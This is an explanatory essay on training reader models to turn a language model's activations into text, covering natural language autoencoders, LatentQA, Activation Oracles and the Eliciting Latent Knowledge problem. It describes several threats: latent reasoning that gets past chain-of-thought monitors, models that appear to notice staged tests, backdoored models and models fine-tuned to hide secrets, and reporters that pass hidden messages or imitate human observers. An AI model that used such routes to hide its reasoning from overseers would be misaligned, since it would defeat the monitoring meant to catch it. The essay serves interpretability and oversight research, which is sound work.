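# Training a separate model to translate a language model's hidden reasoning into text, and choosing what it should optimise

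## What is being translated, and why a second model is needed

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text, a small piece at a time. To do this, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, which people cannot read. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to establish what these numbers represent. One of its newer methods is to train a second language model, called a reader, to take activations from the model under study and describe them in plain English. People who check models for dangerous behaviour want this most, because some of what a model computes never appears in the text it writes. Nobody has a set of correct translations to train the reader on, so developers have to use a substitute. A reader can do well on the substitute while writing text that is plausible but false.

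### From tokens to activations

A model's software first cuts the input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The essay *Reflections on Neuralese* describes the steps that follow. In each run, called a forward pass, the model turns every token into a vector, a list of numbers that is thousands long in a large model, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and a further step then processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token from these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again to get the next one.

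An activation is the list of numbers a language model computes at one layer and one token position. A 20-token prompt in a 60-layer model produces 1,200 of these lists. The numbers have no labels. Nobody designed the encoding each layer uses to pass information to the next; it developed as training adjusted the model to predict text well.

Suppose a user asks, "Tom has 8 apples, gives away 3, then doubles what is left. How many does he have?" and the model answers only "10". The model's layers combined the 8, the 3 and the doubling, but the number of apples left before doubling, 5, does not appear in the text.

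### Reasoning in words and reasoning in numbers

The same model could have written "8 − 3 = 5, and twice 5 is 10" before giving its answer. Researchers call written working of this kind a chain of thought. It lets the model carry out more steps in sequence than a single forward pass allows. A pass has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can do in sequence, and information within it moves only from earlier layers to later ones. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that a result from a late layer can get back to an early one only through the chain of thought. The model writes the result down as a token, and the next pass takes that token as input to its first layer. Any long enough sequence of dependent steps therefore has to go through the written text at some point, which is why Korbak and colleagues describe the chain as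 working memory.

Latent reasoning is reasoning that a model does in its activations and does not write out. It is informally called neuralese, though some writers use that word only for models that feed their own vectors back in instead of tokens.

There is good evidence that ordinary models do some of it. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, go back to an experiment that Lindsey and colleagues ran in 2025 on Claude Haiku 3.5, a model made by the company Anthropic. The question was the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Before the model produced "Austin", the researchers found an internal component for Texas at work, although the question did not name the state. When they suppressed that component and put one for California in its place, the model answered "Sacramento". So the unspoken step existed, and the answer depended on it.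 (One reservation is that the components belonged to a replacement network built to imitate Haiku. The changed answer, though, came from Haiku itself.)

Models can also do arithmetic on recalled facts without writing out any steps. In January 2023 Leo Gao guessed that future models would still struggle to combine facts without a chain of thought. He posed a test question for 2026, which asked for the sum of uranium's atomic number and the age at which the mathematician Euler died. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, gave the question to Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both now older models, and allowed no written steps. Each model was right 128 times out of 128. The model has to retrieve 92 and 76 and add them before the first token of the answer, which is harder than the problem about Tom's apples.

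How far hidden reasoning can go depends on how many steps fit between one readable token and the next. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) develops a measure of this called opaque serial depth, which is roughly the longest path through a model's computation that never passes through something people can interpret. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) find that across models with public weights, their version of the measure mostly follows the number of layers and has grown slowly in recent years. They expect slow growth to continue for standard designs. Designs that carry unreadable states from one step to the next could raise it a great deal. Reports about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made this worry much more prominent in September 2026.

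Developers already run automated monitors over models' chains of thought. These monitors catch some misbehaviour, because models that exploit a flaw in a task often write that they are doing so, in phrases such as "Let's hack" (an example from Korbak and colleagues). But a chain of thought can look harmless if the harmful part of the reasoning is short enough to fit in the activations. Redwood Research therefore treats the ability to reason opaquely as a key risk factor for scheming, in which a model pursues hidden aims while appearing to cooperate.

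Before release, developers test models in staged scenarios, and good behaviour in a scenario means less if the model has registered that it is staged. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports results from a reader trained on Claude. In a test of destructive actions during coding, the reader's text showed signs of this awareness 16% of the time, though Claude never wrote that it suspected a test. The figure was 26% of problems on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and under 1% in real conversations from users who had agreed to let Anthropic train on their data. These percentages depend on the reader's accuracy. The gap between tests and real use is harder to attribute to random error than any single figure, but it could still reflect another difference between them, such as the artificial style of test prompts.

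### What the older tools return

Researchers could examine activations before anyone trained a model to translate them into text. A researcher might take an activation from a middle layer, at a token near the end of the apples prompt.

She could fit a probe, a small classifier, usually linear, that learns to detect one chosen property from activations with known labels. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) cites work by Ramjee in which probing exposed misaligned reasoning in a deliberately backdoored model whose output looked fine. But she has to think of the property first. A probe for "the value 5 is present" only detects whether the 5 is there, and she would have no reason to build it unless she already suspected a 5.

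Or she could use the logit lens, which takes an activation from the middle of the model and turns it into a ranking of likely words, using the conversion that normally comes after the last layer. For the apples, the top words might be "5", "five" and "10". The ranking wouldn't show whether the 5 is the number of apples left or a poor early guess at the answer.

A sparse autoencoder gives a richer result. It is a separate network that learns a long list of features from many activations, then rebuilds each activation from just a few of them. It might rebuild the apples activation from features named "small whole numbers", "subtraction" and "fruit". Šekrst and Geld stress that training rewards accurate rebuilding from few features, whether or not anyone can read them. A person or another model names each feature after training, by looking at the texts that activate it most and judging what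 they have in common. The name may describe something that merely tends to accompany what the feature does.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) identifies a limit that the logit lens and the sparse autoencoder share: every result is a weighted sum of items from a fixed vocabulary. This loses how the items relate. For example, "Five apples remain after the gift, and the model is about to double them" contains a 5, a subtraction and a doubling, but it also gives their order and what each applies to. A sentence can express these relations without a predefined list, and a person can read it without special training. However, it can also be wrong about all of this, in far more specific ways than a list can.

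### A target model, a reader and an objective

The proposal has three parts. The target model is the language model under study, which its developers freeze so that it does not change while they read it. The reader takes an activation from the target and writes an explanation, which may be a phrase or several paragraphs. Papers also call the reader a decoder, a verbalizer, an explainer or an activation oracle. The objective is the quantity that training raises or lowers. It serves as the working definition of a good explanation, because the reader learns to write whatever improves the score.

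*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) treats the target as a pipeline from input to hidden representation to output. In this framework, an explanation should cover both what information about the input the representation holds and how that information influences the output. In the apples example, "there is a 5" would describe what the activation holds, and "the model doubles it to get the answer" would describe how it influences the output.

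Asking the target how it got to 10 would be simpler, but its reply would be more output, and need not draw on the activation in question. Korbak and colleagues observe that when someone merely prompts an ordinary model to think aloud, the text is under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as everything else the model writes.

An untrained copy of the target model is not an adequate translator either. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues inserted a mid-layer activation into a plain copy, where a word's vector would normally go, and the copy produced nonsense because it had never been given such an input. Off-the-shelf models can sometimes name a concept that researchers have injected into their activations, but training works substantially better.

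That training takes two forms. Fine-tuning continues training an existing model on examples of the wanted text, so that it becomes more likely to write similar text. Training a reader this way requires correct explanations for it to imitate. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts, each attempt is scored, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. This requires a scoring method that gives correct explanations higher scores than incorrect ones.

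### No dictionary

Engineers can train a French-to-English translator on millions of sentences that people have already translated, but no dataset pairs activations with correct descriptions. Annotators cannot create one because they cannot read activations. Anthropic says it scores explanations indirectly because its researchers don't know what an activation encodes and so cannot check an explanation against it.

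Even in the apples problem, the arithmetic doesn't establish what the activation holds. A person would probably subtract 3 from 8 to get 5, then double it to get 10. But the model could double everything first and subtract 6 from 16, which also gives 10 without producing a 5. The way a person would probably solve the problem is therefore weak evidence of what a particular network computed.

*Reflections on Neuralese* describes one early way around the missing data. Two artificial agents exchanged messages in their own code about which of two bird pictures had a star on it, and researchers trained a classifier to recover the situation that had prompted each message. The essay raises a serious objection to using this method on language models. The request "Please write me secure code" can lead to a plan to write the code honestly or a plan to deceive the user while writing it. A translator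 that correctly recovers the request would give both plans the same translation. The essay also conjectures that most such vectors have no compact and faithful rendering in English, because they can express much that no existing word picks out. If so, a bad score may reflect the limits of English as much as those of the translator.

If the apples activation does hold the 5, then the explanation "The activation holds the intermediate value 5" is true and "The model is recalling a similar word problem" is false. But the false explanation is plausible, because school exercises of this type are common in the text that models learn from. A person with no other evidence might well prefer it.

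Scoring answers to questions with known answers will not distinguish the two explanations if those answers come from the prompt. Whichever explanation a reader favours, they could correctly report that the text is about apples and that Tom gave away 3. Scoring a question about the intermediate value would require knowing that value, which is the missing information.

In reconstruction, the natural language autoencoder's approach, another model turns the explanation back into an activation, which is scored by how close it comes to the original. Šekrst and Geld object that a sentence can contain enough to identify an activation without describing what it does. The phrase "a similar word problem" conveys a good deal about the surroundings, such as the schoolbook style and the sums. If the 5 accounts for only a small share of the activation's numbers, leaving it out makes the reconstruction only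 slightly worse. The true explanation might still score higher, but the margin would depend on the size of that share, and a false explanation that conveyed more of the surroundings could beat it.

The target's written reasoning may not show how it reaches an answer when it answers at once, because writing out the steps is a different computation. If asked to show its working, the target will probably write "8 − 3 = 5", which matches the true explanation. But it would probably write the same thing if it had recalled the answer.

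Changing the activation would distinguish the two. If a researcher could replace the 5 with a 7 and the model then answered "14", the recall story would be hard to defend. But as in the Dallas experiment, she must already know how the activation encodes a 5 to make the swap. Šekrst and Geld note that the analysis behind the Dallas result took a great deal of human effort for each prompt. That much effort is impractical for training a reader, which needs a score for each of the many thousands of explanations it writes.

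## Deciding what counts as a correct translation

Developers have to decide what makes an explanation correct before they can score it. A correct text might carry the same information as the activation, give a listener the same beliefs, have the same effect when someone puts it back into the model, or lead to the same answers to questions as the model's own knowledge. These criteria count different texts as correct, even though they sound equivalent, and each includes some texts that nobody would call a translation.

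### Four definitions and the apples problem

A developer who wants a translation to preserve the activation's information could score a text by how exactly someone can recover the activation from it. But the target model computes every activation from its prompt by a fixed procedure, so anyone with a copy of the model can rerun the prompt and get the same numbers. A word-for-word copy of the apples problem would therefore get a perfect score without mentioning the 5. A text that lists the activation's numbers would also get a perfect score.

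A definition based on beliefs requires the text to leave a listener believing what she would believe if she could decode the activation. This rules out the digits, since no listener learns anything from them. The copied prompt still passes easily if the beliefs are about the situation that produced the activation. But if they are about what the model has worked out so far, the prompt passes only with a listener who assumes that the model does sums the way she does.

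A developer can test whether a translation has the same effect as the original activation by turning the text back into an activation, running the model's remaining layers on it and comparing the result with the original output. The translation "The model is about to answer 10" could pass this test whether the model doubled 5, subtracted 6 from 16 or recalled the answer.

An auditor mostly cares about the target model's own knowledge. When she asks the reader model, "How many apples were left before the doubling?", she wants an answer that matches what the target computed. If she has no record of that computation, she marks the answer against her own. A reader that recovers the prompt and does the subtraction itself is then marked correct for answering "5", whether or not the target computed 5.

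### Matching a listener's beliefs

Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017), who ran the experiment with two bird pictures mentioned earlier, turned the belief definition into a formula in *Translating Neuralese*. They trained pairs of neural-network agents to play cooperative games in which each agent could send the other a vector of 64 numbers. They wanted a dictionary from these vectors to English phrases that people had used for the same tasks.

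Conventional machine translation picks the phrase z′ that most often accompanies a message z, the one with the highest p(z′ | z). Nobody speaks both the agents' language and the human one, but a researcher can make substitute pairs by matching z with what people say in the states where agents send it. However, people and agents may use different strategies. One might report exact coordinates where the other would only announce entering an intersection. Also, a stock phrase that people use in every state will be paired with every message.

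Andreas and colleagues compare beliefs instead. Let s be the speaker's state, for instance which of two birds it has to point out, and let c be what the listener can see. A listener who knows how often speakers send z in each state can work backwards by Bayes's rule:

b(s | z, c) = p(z | s) · p(s | c) ÷ Σₛ′ p(z | s′) · p(s′ | c)

An English phrase gives a listener beliefs in the same way, with human speakers' habits in place of the agents'. The score for translating z as z′ is then

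q(z, z′) = average over situations of Σₛ b(s | z, c) · ln [ b(s | z, c) ÷ b(s | z′, c) ]

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of beliefs are identical and grows the more they differ. The average gives most weight to situations in which speakers are likely to use both z and z′. The best translation is the phrase with the lowest q.

To compare the two methods, suppose two birds are equally likely to be the target in a game. An agent's message implies beliefs of (0.8, 0.2), meaning an 80% chance that it refers to the left bird and a 20% chance that it refers to the right. People playing the same game use three phrases.

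| Phrase | How often people say it when the target is left / right | Beliefs it implies | Chance that it accompanies the message | Divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the orange one" | 28% / 12% | (0.7, 0.3) | 0.248 | 0.026 |
| "not sure" | 60% / 60% | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.600 | 0.193 |
| "the grey one" | 12% / 28% | (0.3, 0.7) | 0.152 | 0.534 |

For "the orange one", the divergence is 0.8 · ln(0.8/0.7) + 0.2 · ln(0.2/0.3), or about 0.026. Belief matching selects this phrase, whereas co-occurrence selects "not sure", which people say most of the time and which gives the listener no information.

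Although the agents are trying to win a game, scoring translations by what the listener does can reward inaccurate ones. Andreas and colleagues show this with an example about shapes. One language has a word for each of three shapes, and the other has only "few" and "many", which describe the number of sides. The listener must pull a lever marked "large" or "small" to match the shape's size. The hexagon is large, but another many-sided shape is small, so only "few" guarantees that the listener pulls the right lever. A translator that optimises behaviour will translate "hexagon" as "few". The listener acts correctly but wrongly believes that the shape has few sides, which is a bad outcome for anyone who wants to understand the speaker.

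Matching beliefs closely also limits how much reward the listener can lose. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the translator's q is at most D, Andreas and colleagues prove that a rational listener loses at most √(2D) in expected reward compared with a listener who shares the speaker's language. In the bird case, the bound for "the orange one" is about 0.23, but the actual loss is zero because the listener still picks the left bird. For "the grey one", the bound guarantees nothing because it is above 1, the largest possible loss, and the listener would be right 20% of the time instead of 80%.

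They tested the method on naming colours, identifying birds, and a driving game in which two cars that cannot see each other have to cross the same roads. They recorded close to 400 driving games between paid human players. Most of the listeners used for scoring were simulated people, who agreed with real people 83% of the time on colours and 77% on the other two tasks.

When Andreas and colleagues translated agents' messages into English, listeners picked the right colour 86% of the time with belief matching and 72% with co-occurrence, where guessing gives 50%. For birds, the figures were 75% and 57%. Listeners did better on colours with belief matching than with untranslated English messages, which gave 83%, presumably because the agents had found a better way to describe colours. Belief matching gave only small gains when translating from English into the agents' code, with 73% against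 70% for colours and 60% against 55% for birds.

The driving game was harder. A simulated person who read the translations and had to pick which of two states an agent had been in was right 57% of the time with belief matching and 45% with co-occurrence, which is worse than guessing. When agents drove alongside replayed human games, belief matching raised the average reward only from 1.49 to 1.54, and agents completed 67% of games with either method. Belief matching was the better criterion throughout, but it recovered little from messages in a game with many steps.

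Translating a language model's activations differs from translating the agents' messages in these games, even though both are called "neuralese". Andreas and colleagues chose translations from a fixed list of common words and phrases, while a reader writes new sentences. They also added random noise to the agents' messages, which helped make each message consistent with several possible states. Activations have no such noise, and very few prompts will produce exactly the same list of thousands of numbers. A listener who could decode an activation perfectly would therefore be nearly certain which prompt produced it, and the text that best matched her beliefs would be that prompt. To avoid this, a developer would have to define the beliefs over something coarser, such as intermediate values or plans. She would then need to know how likely each activation is given each value or plan, and she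 has no data on that.

### The vault and two reporters

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical work on AI safety, took up the definition based on the model's own knowledge. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with the example of a vault that contains a diamond.

An AI system operates the vault's machinery. One part, the predictor, is a network that takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches for actions whose predicted footage people rate highly. Many sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might let a thief take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the lens. The footage would still look perfect. However, the predictor's forecast could only be accurate if its activations somewhere represented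 the fact that the camera would be showing a fake.

The developers therefore add a reporter, another network that reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train it on cases where people are sure of the answer and hope that it will also answer honestly when people are unsure.

Training could produce two quite different reporters. Christiano and colleagues describe them for a simplified case in which both the predictor and the person reason with a Bayes net, a diagram of variables with arrows showing which depends on which. The direct translator finds the predictor's variables that correspond to a human concept and converts them into that concept. If the predictor stores what is at every position in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and reports whether it is inside the vault. The human simulator takes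 only the actions and the footage from the predictor, then works out what a person who saw them would conclude.

Both reporters answer "yes" when the diamond is safe and "no" when a thief takes it in plain view. They disagree only when people can't detect the theft, in which case the translator answers "no" and the simulator answers "yes". People can't label that case correctly, so it is not in the training set. The two reporters therefore have the same loss on the training set, and training on these labels doesn't favour the translator. If the labellers occasionally make a mistake, training favours the simulator, because it reproduces the mistake and gets a lower loss.

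Better labels don't rule out a reporter that merely imitates an observer. The developers could have a trusted person sabotage the vault and then label the footage herself, since she knows what she did. But a reporter that imitates an extremely thorough observer would still match her labels. The developers could also use AI assistants to extend what people understand, but a reporter could then imitate people with that extended understanding. It would still miss a theft that relied on something those people didn't understand.

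### Penalties for the wrong reporter

If both reporters fit the labels, developers can try to influence which one training produces by adding a regulariser, a penalty in the training loss for some property other than wrong answers. Christiano and colleagues considered several regularisers. For each one, they looked for a conceivable predictor that would make it fail, even an unlikely one, because they wanted a method that would work however training shaped the predictor.

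Penalising complexity can favour the translator over the human simulator when the predictor is small, but this can reverse as the predictor grows. The simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, which stays the same size. The translator needs only a conversion for each concept, but the conversion can get longer. Suppose (with invented figures) that the human model takes 1,000 units to describe and the conversion takes 200. The penalty favours the translator. If a larger predictor works in terms of atoms or fields and the conversion for "diamond" now takes 5,000, the penalty favours the simulator. Christiano and colleagues give a worked example in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by simple rules. The translator must store the exact cell pattern of each object that people recognise, so its length grows in proportion to the number of cells. The rules that people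 use for how objects behave grow more slowly.

A penalty on computation time assumes that the simulator must do a lot of inference for each question, while the translator can look up work the predictor has already done. But looking things up also takes a lot of computation in a predictor with ten trillion variables, and the inference needed for the training questions may be fairly easy. Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about this penalty, because they can't rule out a cleverly chosen dataset that gives the translator a lasting advantage in speed.

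Another proposal is to penalise a reporter for reading variables that the predictor computes late. This is meant to discourage a reporter that simulates what a person would believe from the footage, because the predictor computes the footage last. The penalty fails if the predictor can predict what people will believe before it can predict what is true. Suppose a thief first rigs the camera to show the diamond forever and only later decides whether to steal it. Once the camera is rigged, people will believe the diamond is safe whatever the thief decides, so the reporter can give that answer without reading any later variables.

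Another penalty applies to reporters that would work with many different predictors. It is meant to catch the simulator, which needs only the footage, and spare the translator, which depends on the details of one predictor. A bad reporter can avoid the penalty by checking that it is attached to the expected predictor and writing nonsense if it is not. This check is easy when the predictor has a short description, for example if it simulates simple physical laws.

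Developers could also compare answers across many inputs. If two nearly identical thefts differ only in whether a person could notice them, and the reporter mentions only the noticeable one, it is probably a simulator. The counterexample is a reporter whose false stories pass every consistency check that people can apply. The computation needed to produce these stories depends mostly on the human model, so for a large enough predictor it could be less than translating requires. Christiano and colleagues call this argument "very far from watertight", and it is the weakest of their counterexamples. It gives a reason to think that a procedure for telling such consistent stories with little computation might exist, but doesn't provide one.

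None of this proves the problem unsolvable. Christiano himself put the chance of a worst-case solution at perhaps 50%.

### Later replies

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) then offered prizes for new ideas and received 197 proposals, which it grouped by the counterexamples that defeated them. *ELK prize results* describes one family of proposals that would reward the reporter when its answers help a second model. In the most common version, the second model guesses the predictor's activations, which is much the same idea as the reconstruction training now used for readers. ARC objected that the reporter could pass information through its choice of phrasing, or through arbitrary answers to questions that people can't check. Entrants proposed removing variations in wording and requiring consistent answers. ARC thought these fixes made hidden messages much harder to send, but a reporter could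 still use details that observations don't determine.

Another proposal was to compress the predictor's state until it could support answers to questions but not a reconstruction of the footage. The simulator would then lack the footage it relies on. But the most efficient way to compress the state might be to simulate a person and store her conclusions. ARC was unsure that this could be done with little compute, and it accepted that compression makes a bad reporter's task harder.

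Some entrants wanted to train on a series of increasingly careful human judges and extrapolate to a perfect one. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (August 2026) develops a similar idea for language models by conditioning the model on a range of levels of oversight during training, so that developers can ask the deployed model for the answers an ideal evaluator would want. ARC's earlier reply also applies to this method. A model that learns how labels depend on the judge's level may behave badly at a level no real judge had, because no training example shows what should happen there.

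*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) explains the difficulty in causal terms, using the example of a system that answers questions about the weather from a report of measurements. Sunshine affects the measurements, but the developers never observe the sunshine, so their feedback cannot depend on it directly. They can reward answers that fit the measurements, but the system gets no extra reward for reporting its real belief about the sunshine.

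Evidence from actual language models is more encouraging than the worst case. *Split Personality Training* (2026) cites experiments by Mallen and Belrose on "quirky" models, which researchers had trained to make systematic errors. Linear probes recovered the correct answers from the activations even when the models' outputs were wrong. For that knowledge, the conversion from activation to human concept was about as simple as possible, so the counterexample to the complexity penalty did not apply. But people already knew the answers to these questions, and the result may not extend to knowledge that people lack.

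### A reader that sees one activation

The vault's reporter can use the whole predictor, whereas a reader usually gets only one activation. A reader equivalent to the human simulator would recover the prompt from that activation and write what a person would guess the model is thinking. In the apples example, it would write "five apples remain" whether or not the activation encoded a 5.

That route is possible at least sometimes. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) describes training a model to rebuild the input text from the target's activations. The researchers then gave only the rebuilt text to an ordinary language model and asked it the questions used to test readers. It did as well as a reader on half of the tasks, and the input text could partly explain the readers' success on the rest. The readers' scores were therefore poor evidence that they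 did more than rebuild the prompt, though the experiment doesn't establish that they worked that way.

Reading only one vector may limit a simulator more in a language model than in Christiano and colleagues' set-up. In an appendix, they consider a reporter that reads only a single vector, and they believe that essentially the same counterexamples apply. In their set-up, the predictor generates all the later footage from that vector, so the vector must contain everything the simulator needs. A language model's activation may not, because attention steps can fetch information from earlier positions whenever the model needs it. From one position near the end of a long document, a reader probably cannot recover most of the document, so a simulator there would have to guess.

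The same difficulty arises with the translator. ARC rejected proposals that restricted the reporter to a small fixed set of activations, because where a predictor stores a fact may depend on the order in which it inferred things. The 5 might be stored at the word "left" in one version of the apples problem and at the question mark in another. If the translator receives an activation that doesn't contain the 5, a faithful explanation leaves it out. Marking that omission as an error trains the translator to infer the 5 from whatever parts of the prompt it can recover.

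In some ways the reader's problem is harder than the reporter's. In easy cases, people can see for themselves whether the diamond is in the vault, but there may be no easy cases for deciding what an activation holds, and even the apples problem may not be one. Christiano and colleagues restricted their problem to plain facts about the outside world, partly to avoid this sort of ambiguity.

Some of the penalties also work less well for language models. In the vault, a person judges by the footage, which the predictor computes last, so penalising a reader for relying on late variables makes the simulator less likely to be learned. With a language model, the person judges by the prompt, which comes first, so moving the reader to earlier layers would bring it closer to the information the simulator uses. A complexity penalty may not help either, because developers usually build a reader from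 a trained language model, which is already good at predicting what people would write about a text. If the reader began as a copy of the target, the translator may also be easier to learn. *Split Personality Training* cites work in which models explained their own computations better than other models did.

However, researchers have more control over a language model than the vault's owners have over thieves. They could train two copies of a target to solve the apples problem by different routes, one through 5 and one through 16, and give both the same prompt. A translator would write a different explanation for each copy, while a simulator that recovered only the prompt would write the same one for both. Different explanations would not be enough, because, as ARC pointed out about a similar proposal, a reporter can use the internal state as a random seed and vary its answers without being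 right. The explanations would also have to match the trained routes, and the researchers would first have to confirm, by changing the activations, that each copy used its route.

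## Training a reader on questions with known answers

Developers have no dictionary for translating activations into text, but they can train a reader on questions they can already answer. If a developer has told a model to talk like a pirate, she knows how the reader should answer a question about the model's tone, even though she can't read the activation herself. She can then train the reader as she would train any model to answer questions, except that she gives it an activation instead of a passage of text. But her answers come from what she knows about the prompt, and she has to assume that the activation holds the same information.

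### Untrained readers

The first readers were not trained to interpret activations. In 2024, Chen, Vondrick and Mao published a method called SelfIE, and Ghandeharioun and colleagues published a similar one called Patchscopes. Both patch an activation from the target model into a second prompt, which means they run a copy of the model on that prompt and overwrite the vector at one position with the activation. To find out which currency a model associates with a country, a researcher might run the copy on "The official currency of X", replace the vector at X with the country's activation, and see how the copy continues the sentence.

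A copy of the target can serve as the reader without training, whereas a reader from another model family needs at least a fitted mapping between the two models' activations. But the copy's results are erratic. *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2026) attributes this to the unfamiliar input, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did when their plain copy wrote nonsense. The results also depend on the strength of the inserted vector. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* tried five strengths for its SelfIE baseline, up to 50 times the original, and kept the best explanation. The usual scoring of Patchscopes is also generous. Researchers patch the activation into each layer of the reader in turn and count the answer as correct if it appears in any of the resulting outputs.

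### Writing the questions

Pan and colleagues trained the reader instead. They call the task LatentQA, meaning question answering about activations (also called "latents"), and their training method Latent Interpretation Tuning.

The training questions required prompts with a known effect on the target model. Most prompts have no notable effect. For example, a model asked to name the colour of the sky will answer in its usual style. Adding an instruction such as "Imagine you are a pirate" before the question changed the answer to "It be blue, matey". The question "How will the assistant speak?" then had a known answer, "Like a pirate".

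OpenAI's o1-preview wrote the instructions, expanded each one into a dialogue, and then wrote questions and answers about what the instruction was or what follows from it. The dataset has 16,732 examples: 4,670 goals, 3,359 personas and 8,703 cases in which the prompt supplies some piece of information. When o1-preview wrote the answers, it had access to the instructions but not to the activations.

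The reader could learn simply to copy out the instruction, because its words are easy to recover from the activations at their own positions. Pan and colleagues therefore withheld these activations in some examples and supplied only those at the user's question. Attention has already carried information from the instruction to these later positions, so the task is still possible, but the reader has to infer the pirate instruction from the activations at a question about the sky.

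A label can also be wrong because the target didn't follow its instruction. Pan and colleagues dealt with this by wording the instructions more forcefully, or by having a more capable model write the whole dialogue. In the second case, the target only processes pirate talk written by another model, which may not produce the same activations as generating it.

### Inserting the activation and scoring the answer

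The reader starts as a copy of the target. Pan and colleagues took activations from layer 15 of Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, because middle layers tend to hold the most information about meaning. They inserted these activations at the bottom of the reader so that it had as many layers as possible to process them.

Training then lowers the cross-entropy loss. For an activation a, a question q and a correct answer made up of the tokens y₁ to yₙ, the loss is

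loss = − Σₜ ln p(yₜ | a, q, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Each term in the loss is the negative log of the probability that the reader gives to the next correct token, given the activation, the question and the correct tokens so far. Suppose the answer is "Like a pirate" and the reader gives the three words probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. The loss is −ln(0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9), or about 1.02. If training raises all three probabilities to 0.9, the loss falls to about 0.32.

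This formula does not depend on how the reader arrived at the answer. In the apples problem, a reader that does the subtraction itself, as the human simulator would, can lower its loss as much as one that finds a 5 in the activation.

Latent Interpretation Tuning did well on its first tests. In one, the target had a hidden instruction to pretend to be a famous person, and the reader received only activations from the user's side of the dialogue. The reader identified the person more often than GPT-4, an older OpenAI model that read the full dialogue, including the replies. Its lead was 2.7 percentage points on an easy list and 18.7 on a list of scientists. This shows that the activations held information that the visible dialogue did not. However, the target had seen the hidden instruction, so the reader may have just recovered its text. The reader identified 12% of the scientists with a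 one-billion-parameter model and 92% with an eight-billion-parameter model.

### Activation Oracles

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) tried to train a single reader to answer any question about an activation, using a million examples of three kinds.

| Training task | Examples | What the reader has to answer | Source of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context prediction | 600,000 | Which words come just before or after these activations | The text itself |
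| Classification | 336,000 | Yes-or-no questions, such as whether a review is positive | Seven existing datasets |
| Hidden instructions | 64,000 | Questions about the target's instructions | The LatentQA dataset |

Context prediction doesn't require anyone to write questions, so developers can make as much of this data as they like from web pages and chat logs. The words to predict never overlap with the words the activations come from, so the reader can't succeed by naming the current word. But half of the examples ask for the preceding words, which trains the reader to recover the prompt. That skill later makes its answers hard to interpret.

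A reader that receives the activations for a whole sentence can often rebuild the sentence and classify it on its own, so Karvonen and colleagues supplied only a single activation in two thirds of their classification examples.

They also changed how the activation enters the reader. When they overwrote the reader's own vectors, as Pan and colleagues had done, the vectors inside the reader grew during training, by a factor of 20 at the bottom of the model and of 100,000 one layer up. They switched to adding the activation at the higher of these two layers:

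h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v ÷ ‖v‖

Here h is the reader's vector at a placeholder in its prompt, v is the target's activation, and ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. If h has length 10 and v has length 400, the formula shrinks v to length 10 before adding it. This scaling lets one reader handle vectors from different layers, as well as differences between activations. It also discards the length of v, so the reader's output cannot reflect anything the target encodes in that length. Training takes little compute by the standards of the field, about 10 hours on one high-end chip for a model with eight billion parameters.

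### Secrets that the prompt does not contain

The best evidence for the method comes from models fine-tuned to hide something. For a game called Taboo, researchers had fine-tuned 20 copies of Google's Gemma-2-9B, each to give hints about its own secret word without ever saying it. Karvonen and colleagues prompted these models to reveal their words, collected the activations and asked the reader, "What is the secret word in this text?"

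The secret word isn't in the prompt, so recovering the prompt doesn't help the reader find it. The reader had also trained only on activations from the original Gemma, which had no secret word. It identified the right word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. That is too inaccurate for an auditor to rely on, but it is hard to explain unless the reader gets some information from the activations.

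In another test, the target followed a hidden, encoded instruction. The reader recovered the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best other method that used the target's internals, but a method that only prompted the target did better than both. Karvonen and colleagues wrote two versions of each question and used whichever did better on a separate set of prompts. This still required much less work from the user than the older methods, some of which needed several steps of manual tuning.

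They also used the reader to compare models. They fine-tuned six models on bad advice about money, medicine or extreme sports, mixed with ordinary conversation. They gave each model and its original version a harmless request for a joke, subtracted one set of activations from the other, and asked the reader to describe the difference. A GPT-5 agent then used the descriptions to guess what the fine-tuning was about. Its guesses averaged 2 out of 5, the score for identifying the subject. This matched a specialised method, although the reader had never been trained on differences between activations. A higher score required noticing that the model was misaligned, and five of the six models showed almost no misbehaviour outside their subject.

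More data helped, and so did more varied data. The full mixture gave the best result in 10 of 12 combinations of model and test. Because that mixture was both larger and more varied, Karvonen and colleagues separated the two effects by training two readers for Alibaba's Qwen3-8B on 400,000 examples each. One trained only on classification and hidden-instruction questions. The other used context prediction for 60% of its examples, and it did better on most tests despite seeing far fewer classification and hidden-instruction questions. Training on the full million examples gave better results still.

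### Labels from experiments on the target

The LatentQA labels describe a text, and developers assume they also describe the activation. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* instead takes its labels from the target's internals. The researchers run an existing interpretability procedure on the target, write the result as a sentence, and train the reader with the same cross-entropy loss to produce that sentence.

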